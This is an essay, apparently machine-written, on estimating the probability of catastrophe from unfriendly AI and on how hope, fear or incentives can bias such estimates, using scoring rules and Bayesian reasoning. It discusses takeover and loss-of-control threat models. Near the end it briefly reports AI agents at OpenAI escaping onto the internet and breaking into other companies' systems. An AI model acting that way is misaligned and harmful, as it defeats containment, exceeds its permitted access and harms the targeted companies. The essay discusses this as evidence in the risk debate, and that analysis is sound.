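# Estimating the probability of an unfriendly AI without letting preference distort the estimate

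## What is being estimated, and how a wish can distort it

An unfriendly AI is a highly capable artificial intelligence whose goals lead it to act against human survival or human control, whether or not anyone intended this. No AI has yet caused a disaster on that scale, so nobody can calculate the probability from past cases. Published estimates by people who have studied the matter range from below 0.01% to above 99%. Those who give high figures often think the others believe what is comfortable, while those who give low figures attribute the high ones to fear or professional interest. Each group is accusing the other of letting a preference about the outcome distort its estimate. To tell whether that has happened in a given case, one first has to know what the number measures.

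### From "Friendly AI" to P(doom)

The terms date from 2001, when the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* to mean the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. "Unfriendly" meant the opposite, and his examples were Skynet in *Terminator 2* and the agents in *The Matrix*. A shorter introduction from the same institute, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), used similar examples but warned against relying on them. It argued that film-makers give machines human hostility, even having them justify themselves to the hero, whereas a real machine would not be hostile in this way unless someone built it to be.

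In later usage, an unfriendly AI need not be malicious. LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion began, defines it in the wiki entry *Unfriendly artificial intelligence* as an AI that can do great harm and has goals that make the harm useful to it. Those goals need not be opposed to humanity's. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and is indifferent to the people whose resources it uses up. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Friendly AI*, already called the phrase an old term, and most researchers now speak of "misaligned" AI. Because "unfriendly" suggests malice, a reader who finds machine malice silly may end up giving a low probability to the wrong event, a malicious AI.

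P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write it, in a 2009 LessWrong comment, and for years it was shorthand among AI researchers and the forum's regulars. In March 2023, the Astral Codex Ten post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed estimates from 2% for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to over 90% for Yudkowsky, with the blogger's own at about 33%. OpenAI released GPT-4 the same week. Within months Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural networks, were warning the public, and by December the New York Times was writing of a "morbid new statistic".

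The term P(doom) reached the general public in September 2026. On the 8th Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right and that people at the company sincerely think AI might wipe out humanity (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He put the probability at ">10% within the next decade". On the 9th the news site Axios published an explainer on P(doom) for general readers (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

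### Event, time limit and condition

Hubinger's sentence defines its question more clearly than most of its kind. It gives an event (AI kills every human) and a time limit (ten years, so September 2036), and it sets no condition. Changing any of these changes the question, so the probability has to change too.

The event being estimated varies most. As Scribner notes, some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) usefully distinguishes catastrophic from existential risks. A catastrophic risk affects about 10% of the world's population and leaves room for recovery. An existential risk is one from which humanity never regains its full potential, which includes permanent disempowerment or an irremovable tyranny as well as extinction. "Affects" is vague,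 and a stricter version of the threshold counts deaths. A tenth of humanity is now about 800 million people. The 1918 influenza, which Grey and Segerie give as a historical example of catastrophe, killed 50 to 100 million, perhaps 3 to 6% of the people then alive, so it would not meet the stricter threshold.

Forecasters who estimate the probability of doom may be counting different outcomes. If doom means the death of at least 10% of humanity, it includes an engineered pathogen that kills a billion people before the rest rebuild, but not a permanent AI takeover in which nobody dies. If it means existential catastrophe, in the sense of extinction or permanent disempowerment, it includes the takeover but not the pathogen. Extinction counts under both definitions, so its probability can't exceed that of either, but either of those two could be more probable than the other. Someone who says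 2% and means extinction may therefore not disagree with someone who says 20% and means loss of control.

In April 2023, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later headed research at the US AI Safety Institute, gave about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He gave about 20% to extinction and about 20% to an AI takeover, two outcomes that partly overlap. A journalist could honestly report his estimate as 50% or 20%, depending on which outcome they meant. In September 2026 he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", and Chivers (2026) reported the remark under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*.

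The definition of the event being estimated should also include its cause. Grey and Segerie separate misuse, in which people turn AI to harmful ends, from misalignment, in which the system's own goals conflict with what people want. If an obedient AI helps a fanatic design a plague, most people who use the term P(doom) would count the result towards it, even though no unfriendly AI was involved. For the same outcome and date, the probability of a disaster through unfriendly AI is therefore at most P(doom), and could be well below it. The chance that somebody builds an unfriendly AI is also different from the chance that it succeeds.

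Coverage of Hubinger's post shows how reports can drop or change an estimate's time limit. In Fox Business, McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, kept the words "within next decade" in the headline. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* gives no time limit in its headline or summary. Other writers added a date that Hubinger had not given. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post correctly but a few lines later described it as a greater than 10% chance "that AI will destroy us by 2030". Chen's *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026) also attributed the estimate to Coxon instead of Hubinger. By 21 September, the 2030 date had appeared in a national newspaper, in an Irish Times opinion column on whether to invest in a pension, *If AI has a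 '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026).

The date probably came from Coxon, who had written that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Overton (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher quits over AI safety fears*, put those words in a headline. Coxon's sentence contains no probability. He meant the calendar decade, while Hubinger meant the ten years from the day he wrote, so combining their statements produces a claim that neither man made.

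If the risk is the same every year, the misquotation overstates it by more than a factor of two. A 10% chance over ten years is about 1.05% a year, or roughly 4.4% by the end of 2030, whereas a 10% chance by the end of 2030 implies about 22% by September 2036. Constant yearly risk is only a simplifying assumption, and someone who expects superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans at nearly everything) in 2028 would put more of the total early. But Hubinger did not divide his figure by year, so the reporters had no basis for any number for 2030.

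It is just as easy to add a condition without noticing. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, summarised the figure as the chance "without proper safeguards", a phrase that is not in the post. That phrase would make the figure a conditional probability, written P(A|B), which is the probability of A if B is true. An unconditional figure averages over the worlds in which the safeguards work and those in which they don't. Suppose someone thinks proper safeguards are as likely as not, and gives extinction a 1% chance if they exist. An overall 10% then requires 19% without them, because 10% is the average of 1% and 19%. Some forecasters do intend a condition. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, gave 50% in October 2026 for the case in which somebody builds superintelligence. A reader who doubts that anybody will can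 accept his 50% and still hold a much lower figure overall.

Published estimates vary widely. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said below 0.01% in 2024 and has since called doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" (quoted by Scribner). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25%, and Hinton says 10 to 20%. Bengio said about 20% in 2023. Yudkowsky's estimate is above 95%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's is 99.99%. Forecasting panels mostly produce medians in the low single digits.

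### Credence, calibration and scoring

Hubinger's 10% is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in an event is as confident of it as of drawing a red ball at random from an urn in which one ball in ten is red. A credence depends on its holder's evidence and how the holder uses it. In June 2024, Hinton said his own impression was more than 50%, but he gave 10 to 20% after allowing for the views of others. In August 2026 he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Some guesses can still be better than others, and statisticians have ways of judging them.

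Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them occurs. Checking this takes many forecasts, and human extinction can happen at most once, so we can only check a forecaster's calibration on other questions. Calibration is also easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet.

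A scoring rule does better, because it attaches a penalty to each forecast once the outcome is known and so rewards sharpness along with calibration. The rule is proper if a person who wants the lowest expected penalty can do no better than report their actual credence. (It is strictly proper if every other report does worse.) The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Write *q* for the reported probability, and let *x* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The penalty is

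(*q* − *x*)².

If the true chance is *p*, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which rearranges to

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The last term comes from uncertainty about the outcome, so honesty has no effect on it. The squared term is the penalty for reporting something other than *p*, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

If the true chance is 10%, a forecaster who reports 10% has an expected squared error of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.0900. A forecaster who wants the world to be safer, and so lowers the report to 1%, has an expected squared error of 0.1 × 0.9801 + 0.9 × 0.0001 = 0.0981. The increase of 0.0081 is the square of the 0.09 by which the report moved. A frightened forecaster who moves the report up by the same amount, to 19%, also has an expected squared error of 0.0981.

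The Brier score penalizes those two errors equally, but other proper rules do not. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The average penalty is then 0.325 for an honest report of 10%, 0.356 for a report of 19% and 0.470 for a report of 1%, so the hopeful error raises the penalty nearly five times as much as the fearful one. A report of exactly zero carries an infinite penalty if the event occurs. It is debatable which rule suits a question about extinction, but the honest report has the lowest expected penalty under every strictly proper rule.

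Improper scoring rules are common in ordinary life, and they encourage dishonest forecasts. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the report and the outcome, without squaring. If the true chance is 10%, reporting 10% brings an average penalty of 0.18, while reporting zero brings 0.10. A public that marks a forecaster "wrong" every time a 10% event fails to happen is applying something close to this rule, and it teaches forecasters to say zero. Extinction makes the problem worse because forecasts can be scored only if people survive, and in that case the lowest estimate always scores best. Scoring rules therefore cannot settle who is right about P(doom), but they do define an honest answer as the number a person would give if accuracy alone decided the penalty.

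### Keeping likelihood apart from value

Standard decision theory rests on a division of labour. Probabilities represent how likely the outcomes are, utilities represent how much they matter to the person choosing, and the two meet only at the moment of choice. The value of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability given the act multiplied by its utility:

EU(act) = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome).

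Yudkowsky illustrated this in 2001 with a fable about an imaginary planet where two political factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight bitterly in the legislature over which side of the road to drive on. Both wish for fewer traffic accidents, but the Dexters believe that driving on the right produces fewer, and the Sinisters believe that driving on the left does. Accident figures could settle which belief is correct. The inhabitants, however, choose a side partly out of loyalty to their faction, so their answer to a factual question also shows which faction they belong to.

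An example shows why this division is useful. Suppose a precaution against unfriendly AI means a loss of 1 unit, the catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, and the precaution cuts the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The precaution then reduces the expected loss from catastrophe by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units, ten times the loss it imposes. Someone who cares about survival can justify the precaution without claiming that the risk is 20%. Someone else may accept the same probabilities and still reject the precaution, because they assign a smaller loss to the catastrophe or a larger one to the precaution. No evidence about AI would settle their disagreement, because it is about values.

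High stakes can justify acting on a small probability, or spending more on research before acting. On the standard view, they cannot make the event more likely, though some philosophers hold that the stakes may affect what a person ought to believe.

Desirability bias lets utility influence probability, so that a person judges an outcome more likely because they want it, or less likely because they don't. In the example, suppose hope lowers the person's estimate from 2% to 0.02%, with the precaution still halving the risk. The precaution now seems to save only 0.1 units, and the person turns it down even though it is well worth taking. Fear can distort the estimate in the opposite direction. If it raises the estimate from 2% to 20%, the same precaution seems to save 100 units, and the person would give up 50 units for something worth 10 by their own values. They have counted the badness of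 the catastrophe twice, once in the utility, where it belongs, and again in the probability. "Better safe than sorry" is sound advice about what to do, but multiplying probability by utility already takes full account of it.

Preference usually distorts an estimate through motivated reasoning, which means searching for and weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one would like. It seldom involves a decision to believe something pleasant. In Hinton's CNN interview, for example, a reader who hopes the danger is small can take away "wild guess", while one who already wants the world to be alarmed can take away 10 to 20%. Both quote him accurately, but each stops looking after finding the part that suits them. This bias is hard to notice in oneself because each separate step is fair.

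The distortion is also hard to see from outside. A high estimate from an Anthropic employee might serve the company, since, as Shendruk argues, somebody usually profits when insiders warn of extinction. But an employee who stays there could equally have a motive to keep his estimate low enough to feel comfortable staying. Both explanations fit "more than 10%" equally well, so we can't tell from the figure which is right. Simple mistakes also make estimates harder to judge. Shendruk was trying to deflate Hubinger's claim but made it more frightening by mistakenly moving the date to 2030.

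## The case that very low estimates express a wish

Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" reveals little about his motives, but some argue that an estimate of one in a million expresses a wish. Nobody has evidence that could justify so much confidence about machines that do not exist yet, they reason, so the confidence must come from somewhere else, most obviously hope. People do not want to die, or to learn that they ought to be doing something about the danger. The argument has to show both that the evidence does not justify such confidence and that a wish explains the excess.

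### Unwelcome conclusions

*Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes, supplied much of the psychology. Yudkowsky starts by noting that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world. He reasons that if it happens, it will probably be by mistake, so people who judge such risks should know which mistakes humans reliably make.

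Motivated scepticism means scrutinising disagreeable evidence harder than agreeable evidence. Yudkowsky, drawing on the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, says that people ask whether the evidence compels them to accept a conclusion they dislike, but only whether it allows them to accept one they like. Nothing published so far compels anyone to believe that AI will kill everybody, and a great deal allows the belief that it won't. Someone who applies the strict test to danger and the lenient one to safety will estimate a probability near zero, even if the evidence supports a figure well above it.

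Knowledge may make this worse. In experiments that Yudkowsky describes, the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more effort attacking the arguments they disagreed with, and those who knew the most about politics showed the strongest bias, because they could think of more objections. If AI researchers behave the same way, their expertise doesn't protect them from this bias. But the students were evaluating arguments about policy, and psychologists have had to test separately whether wanting an outcome changes how likely people think it is.

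Overconfidence is the better documented error. In a 1977 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, people picked the more common of two causes of death and stated the odds that they were right.

| Odds stated | Correct if well calibrated | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 81% |
| 10,000 to 1 | 99.99% | 87% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | 99.9999% | 90% |

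People who gave odds of a million to one or more were wrong a tenth of the time. That supports the claim that extreme confidence usually exceeds what the evidence justifies, but not the claim that very low estimates express a wish. Nearly a third of the subjects gave odds above 50 to 1 that homicide is more common than suicide, which is false. Presumably none of them wanted homicide to be common. Newspapers report it more, and it comes to mind more easily. So people become wildly overconfident even about matters in which they have no stake, and sometimes they overestimate something frightening.

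The chapter also says that people think differently about extinction than about other subjects. They treat it as what Yudkowsky calls a "separate magisterium", a realm of myth and film where ordinary standards don't apply. People who would never hurt a child say that perhaps humanity doesn't deserve to survive. Others predict the end of the world without expert help, though they would consult an engineer about a bridge. Yudkowsky says this is only his own anecdotal observation. It also fits awkwardly with the theory that very low estimates express a wish, because a person who feels nothing about extinction has no reason to deny that it is coming. Detachment would instead explain careless estimates.

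### What "one in a million" claims

In 2015 the Global Priorities Project, a research group, published an online calculator to help people judge how much AI risk should concern them. One menu let users choose the probability of dangerous superintelligence within a century, and its lowest option was 0.01%. Readers complained that this was far too high. One put the chance of even human-level AI this century at "maybe 1 in a million or less". Scott Alexander, a blogger whose own P(doom) was about 33% in 2023, replied in *On Overconfidence*, a post on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex.

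Alexander replies that giving a prediction a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong means expecting about one error in a million equally confident predictions on comparable questions. At 25 predictions to a page, a book as long as *War and Peace* would hold 37,500, so a million would fill about 27 such books. The reader who gave human-level AI one chance in a million was claiming to be able to fill all 27 with predictions about the next hundred years of science and technology and make about one mistake.

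Alexander also turns the claim into a bet. Each time you say your chance of being wrong is one in a million, you win a dollar if you are right and lose a million dollars if you are wrong. Someone who is wrong that rarely roughly breaks even. Alexander puts the actual error rate of people who say "one in a million" at 5%, half the rate in the experiment Yudkowsky quotes. Even at 5%, they lose an average of about $50,000 per statement.

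Trivia about causes of death is not much like forecasting, but experts who said that some technology would not come also have a poor record. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, and they flew two years later. Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as moonshine less than a day before Leo Szilard saw how to get it. These predictions are famous because they failed, and nobody collects the similar ones that came true. But a handful of failures is enough evidence against a claim of one error in a million, since experts have not made millions of such predictions. More recently, superforecasters, people with a proven record in short-range forecasting tournaments, were among those who most underestimated AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

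Anyone who gives an outcome a tiny probability must also give a tiny probability to every route to it, including routes they have never considered. Alexander's example is the theory that evolution had done the hard part of building a brain by the time it produced a rat, and that intelligence after that was mostly a matter of size. If that theory has a 10% chance of being true, and researchers have a 10% chance of building something at the level of a rat this century, then human-level AI has a probability of at least about 1%. Someone who puts it at one in a million would have to be almost certain that at least one of these two claims is false.

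Very small probabilities can still be justified. Anyone can say that a given ticket will not win a lottery with a hundred million entrants, and could fill the 27 volumes with such statements by going down the list of ticket holders. Alexander compares this to throwing darts. Only a superb player can promise to hit red if half the target is red, but anybody can if all but a millionth of it is. A well-tested model of how the outcomes divide up can justify an extreme figure, though the model may still be the wrong one. Alexander recalls a group of investment bankers who, shortly before the 2007 financial crisis, put the chance of their trading strategy missing its targets in a given year at one in 10¹³⁵. The strategy missed its targets during the crisis.

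### Doubt about one's own argument

The bankers' mistake has a general form, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out for risks of catastrophe. When a report concludes that a disaster has a probability of one in a billion, it has really given the probability on the condition that its own argument is sound. To get the probability that matters, one has to add the cases in which the argument is unsound. Write *t* for one's trust in the argument, *p* for the probability it yields, and *q* for the probability of the disaster if the argument fails. Then

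*P* = *t*·*p* + (1 − *t*)·*q*.

Suppose someone has an argument that the chance of catastrophe from unfriendly AI is one in a million, and trusts it at 95%. Suppose also that they would say 5% if they found that the argument was no good. Then

*P* = 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0025,

or 0.25%, which is 2,500 times what the argument said. Almost all of it comes from the second term. It would make no visible difference if the argument had yielded one in a trillion. To bring the total down to even two in a million with the same *q*, the person would have to trust the argument at 99.998%, allowing it one chance in 50,000 of being wrong.

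Arguments rarely deserve that much confidence. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can be seriously wrong without being retracted. Their test case was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. One popular reassurance was that cosmic rays have produced similar collisions for billions of years without harm. The LessWrong post *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* reports that some people derived probabilities as low as one in 10²⁵ from this. But physicists noticed that black holes made by cosmic rays might fly through the Earth, while slower ones from the collider might not. They had to use a different argument, based on white dwarf stars, to show that the collider was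 safe.

The collider did no harm, as the people with absurdly small estimates expected, but they overestimated how much their argument had shown. If someone has 99% confidence in an argument and would return to their starting estimate if it failed, the argument can lower that estimate at most a hundredfold.

Further arguments can justifiably lower the estimate if they fail independently of the first. If two arguments each deserve 95% trust and their failures are unrelated, both fail in one case in 400, and the total in the example falls from 0.25% to about 0.013%. Four such arguments would bring it back to roughly one in a million. But reasons for thinking AI safe are seldom so separate. "It will only do what we train it to do" and "we would notice in testing" both depend on people being able to tell what a system has learned.

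The formula gives no way to choose *q*, which Ord and colleagues call the harder quantity to estimate. In the example, a *q* of 50% gives 2.5%, while a *q* of 0.01% gives about six in a million. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* proposes falling back on whatever one would have believed without the argument. That works for an election between two candidates, where someone with no other information would start at roughly even odds, and for a lottery, where they would start at one in the number of tickets. For unfriendly AI, people disagree about where to start, some from the history of a species that has survived everything so far and others from the opinion of people who work on the problem. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (wennerberg, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a probability of about 20% to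 misaligned AI ending normal life for most people within a single year, through death, enslavement or the surrounding chaos. Someone who gave even a 1% chance to Hubinger's 10% being the right estimate would already be at 0.1%, but anyone who thinks such researchers have talked each other into their figures will give those figures no weight.

A critic can fairly object that the 5% in the worked example is arbitrary, and that "surely you can't rule it out" would, by the same calculation, give a probability of a quarter of a percent to any alarming claim. Ord and colleagues point out that the formula also works against extreme confidence in the other direction. With the same trust and the same *q*, an argument for Yampolskiy's 99.99% yields about 95.2%. This seemingly small change raises the chance of escaping from one in 10,000 to nearly one in 20.

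### People who looked away

Overconfidence shows only that something other than evidence is keeping an estimate low. To show that it is a wish, one needs to know what people are thinking, and a few have described their own thinking.

The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers is the most candid of them. In the summer of 2026 a new medallist, Jacob Tsimerman, gave up mathematical research for AI safety and asked Gowers to join the advisory panel of an institute he was founding. Gowers agreed because he did not know how worried he ought to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) admits that part of him had been "actively resisting" thinking about the risk, for fear of moral responsibilities he would rather avoid. He asks whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face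 without making a big effort to reduce it. He compares his resistance to his refusal, long ago, to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after someone told him that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian; he never read it and went on eating meat. He put off reading Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the same reason, but then finished it within a day.

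Gowers wanted to avoid an obligation, which isn't quite the wish the argument predicts. The obligation begins at probabilities far below 30%. He repeats Tsimerman's case that cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save over eight million lives in expectation. Someone who wants to escape this duty needs the probability to be negligible, not just low, which might explain why people ask for one in a million when 2% would already mean survival is overwhelmingly likely.

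Gowers declined to look into the question and so kept the opinion he already had, rather than talking himself into a low number. He defended that opinion with what he now calls "layer-1" arguments, which come to mind at once and have well-known replies. In an unreleased recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, his main argument was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. His account is good evidence that avoidance happens. But it is only one case, and he still says he is far too uncertain to recommend any particular estimate, so we can't tell from it how far avoidance had moved his own estimate from the truth.

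Other testimony points to social causes. In *Facing ai extinction (2023)*, published in New Scientist, an AI researcher recalls knowing the arguments for concern but assuming that colleagues had good reasons for ignoring them. After ten years in the field, the researcher concluded that the reasons were mainly cultural and historical, and stemmed from the hype cycles that had disappointed AI researchers before 2012. People who have seen a field's promises fail learn not to make large claims about it, and this caution need not express a wish.

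Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, met the same reluctance in 2018 while drafting a research agenda that he later published with David Krueger. His draft listed biases likely to affect AI developers, and he chose ones whose experiments had survived psychology's replication crisis. A prospective co-author asked him to remove the list, saying that academic AI researchers would not know the psychology. Critch recalls that it was then extremely hard to get academics to agree on any acknowledgement of extinction risk, because they were afraid of looking weird.

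The list concerns developers who have built a system too powerful to stop and must judge whether it is safe. They may suffer from the illusion of control and overestimate their chance of success. Having put years into a design, they may persist with it after it has begun to fail, as software teams are known to do. They will have spent months with the system, and mere exposure makes people fonder of almost anything. Optimism bias, which leads people to think they are less at risk than their peers of cancer, divorce or a car crash, may persuade each team that another team will build the dangerous AI. Critch added insensitivity to scale, meaning that people's intuitions barely change when a harm grows a thousandfold.

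Most of these biases would push a developer's estimate down. But only optimism bias is close to wishful thinking, and it mainly distorts how people compare their own risk with other people's, so it explains less about estimates of an event that would kill everyone together. Critch thought insensitivity to scale could produce errors in either direction. The list gives good reason to distrust a laboratory's assurance about its own product, but less reason to distrust a low estimate from someone who has never built an AI.

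### "Are you just pessimistic?"

People who accuse others of wishful thinking are soon called gloomy, and Yudkowsky has given his critics some grounds for saying so. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that in April 2022 he announced a new strategy, "death with dignity", for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. The announcement was ostensibly an April Fool's joke. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Soares, the institute's president, has not paid into his retirement account for ten years and thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. Forgoing retirement contributions is fair evidence that he believes his estimate, but he might do the same if gloom had shaped it.

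Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Are you just pessimistic?*, one of the online supplements to their book. They describe themselves as more hopeful than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and most other technologies, and less worried than most about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. A gloomy temperament should affect their views on all these subjects, and they say they are gloomy only about AI. If this description is accurate, general pessimism doesn't explain their view of AI, but attachment to the conclusion still could, since both men have built their careers on it.

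They would rather the reader looked at the argument. They observe that someone could write hundreds of stories in which the world two centuries from now contains exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Nobody would give that outcome a middling probability just because there were plausible stories on both sides. It is too specific to come about unless something powerful is steering towards it. They think the same is true of an outcome in which a superintelligence leaves humans alive and well, so they call the hopeful stories wishful thinking.

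This is Alexander's dartboard with a good future as the tiny patch, whereas a person who puts the risk at one in a million sees extinction as the tiny patch. Either can defend an extreme number if their picture of the target is right, but counting stories can't settle whose picture is right. Nobody is trying to produce eight purple whales, while thousands of engineers are trying to produce AI that does what people want, so the comparison depends on another claim in the same reply. The claim is that present methods give humans very little ability to choose what an AI steers towards, which is an engineering question that evidence can bear on.

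*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, September 2026), a post marking a year since the book's publication, describes the summer's incidents, in which AI agents at OpenAI got out onto the internet and broke into other companies' systems. The incidents are a good reason not to be sure that developers can keep their systems contained, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a more capable system would kill everyone. They are still the right kind of evidence to argue about, because their relevance doesn't depend on whether the people citing them are gloomy or cheerful.

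### From a motive to an error

Yudkowsky ends his chapter by warning against its most tempting misuse, which is dismissing a view because it seems to fit the pattern of some psychological error. Any true idea that makes someone uncomfortable will seem to fit such a pattern, so the fit proves little. He advises first showing that the other person has the facts wrong, because their psychology doesn't matter if they have the facts right.

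A person's motives affect how much we can learn from their opinion. Suppose a reader puts the probability of some danger at 10%, then hears an expert call it negligible. If the expert would say this 90% of the time when the danger was absent and 30% of the time when it was real, the reader should lower their estimate to about 3.6%. Now suppose the reader discovers that the expert, out of hope, would have said it 90% of the time in either case. The opinion then carries no information, so the reader should return to 10%. They have no reason to go higher, because discovering the expert's wish doesn't make the opinion evidence of danger.

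People's hopes also predict their estimates poorly. Hubinger and Amodei have as much reason as anyone to want AI to be safe, and more reason than most to want to believe their own work is harmless, yet both give estimates of 10% or more.

Some very low estimates also come with reasons. Under *ai might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter put the risk of human extinction in the next ten years at about one in ten million. The commenter explains that a typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which would suggest a risk of about one in 100,000 per decade, a hundred times higher than the commenter's own figure. Calling the estimate a wish would ignore this reasoning, which has an obvious weak point because no earlier mammal built machines that might become more capable than itself. A reader who trusted the estimate at 99%, and would otherwise say 1%,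 should arrive at about 0.01%, a thousand times the commenter's figure. The commenter could reply that 1% is a strangely high extinction risk for a species that has never come close to extinction in recorded history. The reader would need an argument about AI to answer that, because the commenter's hopes have no bearing on it.

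## The case that high estimates are the distorted ones

Sceptics make the same accusation against people who give high estimates. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that when Hubinger backed Coxon in September 2026, many readers took his post for a blunder or for "fear marketing", because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. On this view, people are rewarded for predicting doom, which keeps their estimates high whatever the evidence. Sceptics also argue that worried people treat one another's worry as evidence, and that every past prediction of the end of the world has failed.

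### What a prophet of doom gains

Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), applies the term to Coxon and Hubinger. He argues that a machine that could kill everyone must be very powerful, so warning about it also makes the technology sound impressive and leads investors to conclude that the work deserves a huge share of society's resources. The warning also gives AI developers a reason to continue, since conscientious people had better build such a machine before unscrupulous ones do. Seymour accepts that the two men are sincere, but charges that their belief happens to suit their industry.

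The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), puts more weight on vanity. He thinks Silicon Valley has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and now believes it. If only a genius could have made the machine, calling it dangerous flatters its maker. Belief in the danger can also come with a community. Someone who moves to a new city to work on preventing extinction may find friends, a job and a sense of purpose there, and could lose all three by deciding that the risk is one in a million.

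Money is another possible source of distortion. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus guesses that people who warn of doom have raised close to a billion dollars for their cause, perhaps more. He also thinks they have enriched the companies they fear, because investors put in billions more every time somebody says that AI will kill us all.

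Marcus offers no figures to show that investment follows warnings. AI systems improved greatly over the same years, which would have attracted investors anyway. Even if warnings do bring in money, the money may not be why companies believe them.

The marketing theory can be roughly tested. If insiders were exaggerating to sell a product, they would give higher estimates in public than in private. Coxon says the reverse is true. In a post that Marcus reproduces, Coxon writes that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press "to sound sensible", while he hears the same people express fear. This is one former employee's account, but Marcus accepts it as evidence of what people at the two companies think, even though he rejects Coxon's forecast. In an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies also asked the US government to support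 tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Such a request would be an unusual way to sell AI, although established firms can profit from rules that hold back their rivals.

Many people who warn about AI also lose something by doing so. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, lists people who left AI companies before Coxon. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 amid disputes over safety, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. People who resign give up at least a salary, and they may attract abuse. After Coxon's post, according to Marcus, people spread falsehoods about how long he had worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Such losses are good evidence that a person is sincere, but poor evidence that they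 are right. Hubinger kept his job, so this evidence of sincerity is missing in his case.

If money distorts estimates, it should also distort the estimates of people who want to keep building AI. Anthropic alone might be worth $2 trillion, which is 2,000 times Marcus's billion dollars. Employees who own shares in such a company have a financial incentive to believe that its product is safe enough to sell.

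### Fear as its own evidence

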